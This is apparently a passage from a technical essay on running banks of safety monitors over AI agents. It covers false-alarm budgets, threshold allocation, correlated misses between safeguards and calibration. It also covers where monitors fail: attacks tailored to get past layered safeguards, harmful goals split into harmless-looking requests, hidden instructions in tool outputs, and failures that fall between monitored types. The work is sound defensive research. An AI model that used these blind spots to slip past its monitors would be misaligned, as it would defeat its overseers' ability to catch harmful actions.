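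Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs*, modelled a similar choice in cancer screening. They compared ten hypothetical blood tests, each for one cancer, with a single hypothetical test for all ten, in 100,000 Americans aged 50 to 79. Each separate test had a false-alarm rate of 11%. Women took all ten tests and men took the seven relevant to them, so if false alarms are independent, 69% of women and 56% of men without cancer would get at least one. Overall, the separate tests flagged 62% of people without cancer, while the pooled test flagged 0.5%. The separate tests found 412 of the 473 cancers and the pooled test found 298.

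GRAIL, which sells a multi-cancer test, funded this comparison. The comparison allowed the separate tests more than 100 times as many false alarms as the pooled test. Holding the separate tests to the same combined false-alarm rate as the pooled test, 0.5%, would lower their recall. If their scores followed normal distributions like those in the earlier example, their recall would fall from 87% to 17–20%, compared with 63% for the pooled test.

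Extra alarms can also make reviewers less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each review beyond a set capacity. A guard scored 125 actions by coding agents and selected which ones to send to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the guard sent the reviewer 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when it sent all of them. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the percentages are only illustrative.

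### Dividing a fixed budget

An operator who can afford only a 1% false-alarm rate has to divide it among the monitors. In the earlier example, each failure type raises a different measurement by 4 standard deviations, and a typed monitor with threshold t catches a share Φ(4 − t) of its type. With an equal division, the results are:

| Monitors in the bank | False-alarm rate of each | Threshold | Recall on each type |
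|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 2.71 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 61% |

Recall falls fairly slowly because extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution that raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 reduces false alarms by a factor of 100. Recall falls more when signals are weaker. If failures raise their measurement by 3 instead of 4, recall is 75% with one monitor and 46% with ten, so every failure type becomes a blind spot.

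The bank of three monitors catches 90% of type C failures, compared with 1% for the pooled linear probe and 69% for the likelihood ratio. However, its recall on type A is 90%, compared with 95% for the pooled linear probe, and its pooled recall is 90%, compared with 93% for the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio with equal weights does as well as the bank on every type, so a sufficiently flexible pooled monitor can match separate monitors.

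These figures apply only if each monitor uses exactly the right measurement. For separate probes trained on examples of failures, sharing the budget equally lowers recall from 89% to 80% for the probe trained on 900 failures, from 39% to 26% for the one trained on 90, and from 6% to 3% for the one trained on ten.

False alarms that overlap take less time to review, because the operator reviews a case only once even if several monitors flag it. If n monitors each have a false alarm rate of p, Gao shows that their combined rate is at least p and at most np, however the alarms are related. Ten monitors at 1% each together flag between 1% and 10% of harmless cases. If their scores on harmless inputs have a correlation of 0.5, they flag 6.7%, and with a correlation of 0.9 they flag 2.9%.

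The operator can use this saving to lower the thresholds. Under a 1% budget for ten monitors, recall per type rises from 82% to only 83% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 90% at a correlation of 0.9. This assumes that each failure still raises only its own monitor's score.

### Giving some types a larger share

Types differ in how often they occur and how much harm a missed failure does. Let a type's weight w be its share of failures multiplied by the harm from missing one. The best division of the budget makes this product equal for every monitor:

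w × (extra recall per extra unit of false-alarm rate)

If the product were higher for type C than for type A, the operator could prevent more harm by moving some of the budget from A to C. Economists call this rule equal marginal benefit.

In the Gaussian example, the extra recall per unit at threshold t is e^(4t−8), so the thresholds must satisfy

t_C = t_A + ln(w_A/w_C)/4

and likewise for B. Suppose that missing a type B failure does five times as much harm as missing a type A failure, and missing a type C failure does 20 times as much. A budget of 990 false alarms among 99,000 harmless inputs then divides as follows:

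| Type | Share of failures | Harm per miss | Weight | Threshold | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 2.56 | 517 | 92% |
| B | 9% | 5 | 0.45 | 2.73 | 309 | 90% |
| C | 1% | 20 | 0.20 | 2.94 | 164 | 86% |

Type C gets about a sixth of the budget although it makes up 1% of failures. An equal division would be best if missing a type B failure did ten times as much harm as missing a type A failure, and missing a type C failure did 90 times as much. But choosing the wrong division would add little harm here, since the allocation in the table reduces the total harm from missed failures by only about 7% compared with an equal one.

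Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, derived a similar rule for geneticists who test a huge number of genetic variants at once. They allow the size of the shift to vary. A test for a shift of ξ gets the threshold ξ/2 + c/ξ, where c is the same for every test and keeps the total within budget. For four types of equal weight and a 1% budget, the rule gives:

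| Shift | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.65% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.30% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 99% |

The easiest failure type to detect needs almost none of the false-alarm budget, and any budget given to the hardest would be wasted. *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* (2015) also notes that the optimal share is largest for shifts of intermediate size. The rule can therefore leave little or no budget for a severe failure type that is hard to detect. An operator who needs a minimum recall on such a type has to set its threshold first, then divide the remaining budget among the other types.

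Operators can only guess at the harm from a miss, and with ten known failures they can barely estimate the shift. Roeder and Wasserman found that poorly chosen weights usually do about as well as equal weights, or better. The main exception is when shifts are large, but recall is then high with either set of weights.

### When monitors make the same mistakes

Operators sometimes run several monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the same failures, the share that both miss is

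m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two monitors that each miss 20% will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 12% if ρ is 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested the assumption of independence on seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, an open language model. The safeguards were a guardrail model, two activation probes, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that takes a majority vote over altered copies of each prompt. The researchers measured three things:

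- whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when an attacker tailors the prompts to each safeguard separately
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt
- how often attacks succeed when all the safeguards run together.

On the first measure, the correlations between pairs that did not include the guardrail model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two independent rounds of attacks on the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is well within the variation between rounds. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs. The safeguards did not fail independently, but most of the dependence arose because some requests were more likely to succeed than others. The study found no sign that any pair shared a special weakness.

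On the second measure, all the safeguards received the same 800 attack prompts. The guardrail model blocked 786 of them, while four other safeguards left the model's response unchanged on at least 770. Two safeguards that do almost nothing will fail on the same prompts, so their correlation is weak evidence of how they work.

The third measure showed that testing safeguards separately can overestimate how well they work together. Based on the separate tests, the researchers would have expected 47% of attacks to get past all six safeguards other than the guardrail model. When these six ran together, 57% of attacks got through, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. With all seven running, 2% got through, barely better than the 3% for the guardrail model alone.

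The safeguards' false alarms also overlapped. When each of the seven ran alone, at least one caused a refusal on 60% of 100 harmless prompts. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81%. Running all seven together raised it to 83%, because some safeguards change what the model generates, and the combination causes refusals that none causes alone. Monitors that only score inputs would not interact this way, so 60% is the better guide for them.

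None of these safeguards specialises in a failure type. When each monitor targets one failure type, detecting that type depends mainly on one monitor, so correlated misses matter less than they do for monitors that are meant to back each other up. Correlated false alarms are an advantage in either case.

Choosing monitors from different model families does not stop them from making the same errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge true and false claims and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. With one kind of linear probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using probes instead of the models'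 answers lowered this share from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because the probes were individually more accurate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the dependence as an effective number of independent judges:

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine language models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.44. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset.

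### Thresholds on unfamiliar traffic

Fomin's probe flagged far more harmless text in some datasets than in others, and other monitors have the same problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of two probes so that each flagged 1% of a collection of general instructions. One probe then flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark and 15% of those in another test set, while the other flagged 7% and 1%. The benchmark is a difficult test because its harmless prompts are counterparts to its harmful ones, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms.

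In a bank of monitors, one bad threshold can use up the whole false-alarm budget. The bank flags at least as many harmless cases as its worst monitor does, so if one monitor flags 26% of them, the bank's false-alarm rate is at least 26%, even if the other nine monitors each flag only 0.1%.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found similar changes in detectors of prompt injection. ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8% of ordinary text, but 30% and 67% of harmless tool outputs in two tests for agents. In the first test, agents read an average of 3.5 outputs per task, so flagging 30% of outputs blocked 69% of tasks. The formula for independent alarms gives 71%.

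False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent tests. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one tended to do so on the other, and Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on inputs like those agents receive, flagged less than 1% of harmless inputs in both. An operator should therefore set thresholds using harmless traffic in the same form as the monitor's real inputs.

Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases with which an operator can be 95% confident that a threshold's false-alarm rate is at most a:

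n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − a)

To be 95% confident that a monitor's false-alarm rate is within a given limit, the operator needs 59 harmless cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If ten monitors split a combined limit of 1% equally, each has a limit of 0.1% and needs 2,995 cases. All ten can use the same cases, but being 95% confident about every threshold at once takes up to 5,300. Checking only the combined rate takes fewer. The operator can choose provisional thresholds on other data, then move them all together until the combined rate is within 1%, which requires as few as 299 cases.

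With the minimum number of cases, the operator must set the threshold at the highest harmless score, which may be too high to catch many failures. The guarantee also applies only to traffic that resembles the calibration data. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% to 20%.

### Sorting alarms by severity

An operator can tolerate more alarms if people review only the serious ones. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tried this on an AI system that checks company documents for an audit. In 220 test runs, their monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 243 were critical. They sorted the findings by scope, meaning what each monitor examined, and by severity:

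| Scope | All findings | Critical findings |
|---|---|---|
| Documents or processing stages within a single run | 10,136 | 0 |
| Differences between runs | 97 | 23 |
| The structure of the whole system | 220 | 220 |

Simple rules sent the critical findings to people and the other 10,210 to automatic tracking, which cut the number needing human review by a factor of 43.

The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because 98% of all findings came from two monitors that each kept reporting one problem. One produced all 220 structural findings by raising the same alarm in every run, because the test software had counted hidden system files as documents. The other produced 10,057 findings about a single defect, the use of an invoice template on every kind of document. Grouping repeated alarms would have saved most of the work without any judgement of severity.

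The sorting also used a severity that the researchers had assigned to each monitor in advance, not an assessment of each finding, so a serious problem found by a low-severity monitor would have gone to automatic tracking. The researchers had planted one error in the documents for each of 100 runs, and the monitors' findings in these runs looked no different from those in matching runs without errors. A smaller review queue is therefore no evidence that it contains the important failures.

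Sorting alarms by severity requires each alarm to include some information about the failure. A bank of separate monitors provides this, and so does one model with a score for each failure type. A pooled monitor with a single score can only rank cases by that score.

### Labels, definitions and changing models

Each separate monitor needs examples of its failure type for training and additional examples for testing. At the minimum of 29 test cases per type given earlier, ten types require 290. A pooled monitor needs the same test cases to check for blind spots, but it can be trained on failures that aren't labeled by type.

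Probes also need more work whenever the underlying model changes. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a probe of the same design for a second model, Llama-2. It blocked 49% of one class of attack prompts, while the Vicuna probe blocked none. The three safeguards that examined only the prompt blocked the same share on both models. An operator with ten probes, each for a different type of failure, would have to retrain and recalibrate all ten after a model update. The operator can reuse the labelled conversations if they still resemble the new model's behaviour.

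Definitions also add work because people disagree about them and change them. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who labelled the same 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

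When monitors are separate, changing one definition can affect several of them. RouteGuard's experts, for example, learned to answer "none" for violations outside their own domain. If its developers moved a kind of scam from the misconduct domain to the cyber domain, they would have to relabel the examples and retrain both experts and the router. A pooled monitor with a single verdict would need no change, because the scam counts as "bad" under either definition.

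### Failures between types

Some failures involve several types without being a strong example of any. Suppose a failure in the Gaussian example splits its shift equally between two measurements, so each rises by 2.83 instead of one rising by 4. A bank of three monitors catches 79% of such failures, compared with 90% of failures that involve one type. With ten monitors, the figures are 64% and 82%. Separate monitors might miss a case of fraud that relies on a mild cyberattack, for example.

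Other failures fit none of a monitor's categories. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some, the user had split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, and in others, a tool had returned a hidden malicious instruction. The guardrail models they tested had no category for hidden instructions, and monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUROC of only 0.52 on hidden instructions. Monitors that judged whether the agent's own action was harmful had AUROCs of 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on hidden instructions.

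An operator can therefore run a broad monitor of the agent's actions alongside the typed monitors to catch cases that none of them covers. The broad monitor would need its own share of the false-alarm budget. In the example with ten typed monitors, giving it one-eleventh of the budget lowers recall on each type by less than 1 percentage point.

### Thresholds that are hard to check

The monitors for rare types are also the hardest to keep calibrated. If a monitor should flag 0.1% of harmless cases, an operator who reviews 1,000 harmless cases will see no false alarms 37% of the time. If the true rate has doubled to 0.2%, the operator will still see none 14% of the time. Real failures provide even less information because they are so rare. In the earlier example, only one input in 10,000 is a type C failure.

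Splitting the data into groups makes the shortage worse. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which could easily be mistaken for a perfect false-alarm rate. In another test, the monitors based on visible text flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Several groups of tasks in that test had too few cases to set separate thresholds for them.

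Operators can partly make up for this by regularly running stored failures and recent harmless traffic through every monitor. The stored failures show whether a quiet monitor still catches known examples, and the harmless traffic shows whether its false-alarm rate has changed. Neither test shows whether new failures of that type still resemble the stored ones, so someone has to keep looking for new examples even when the monitor raises no alarms.
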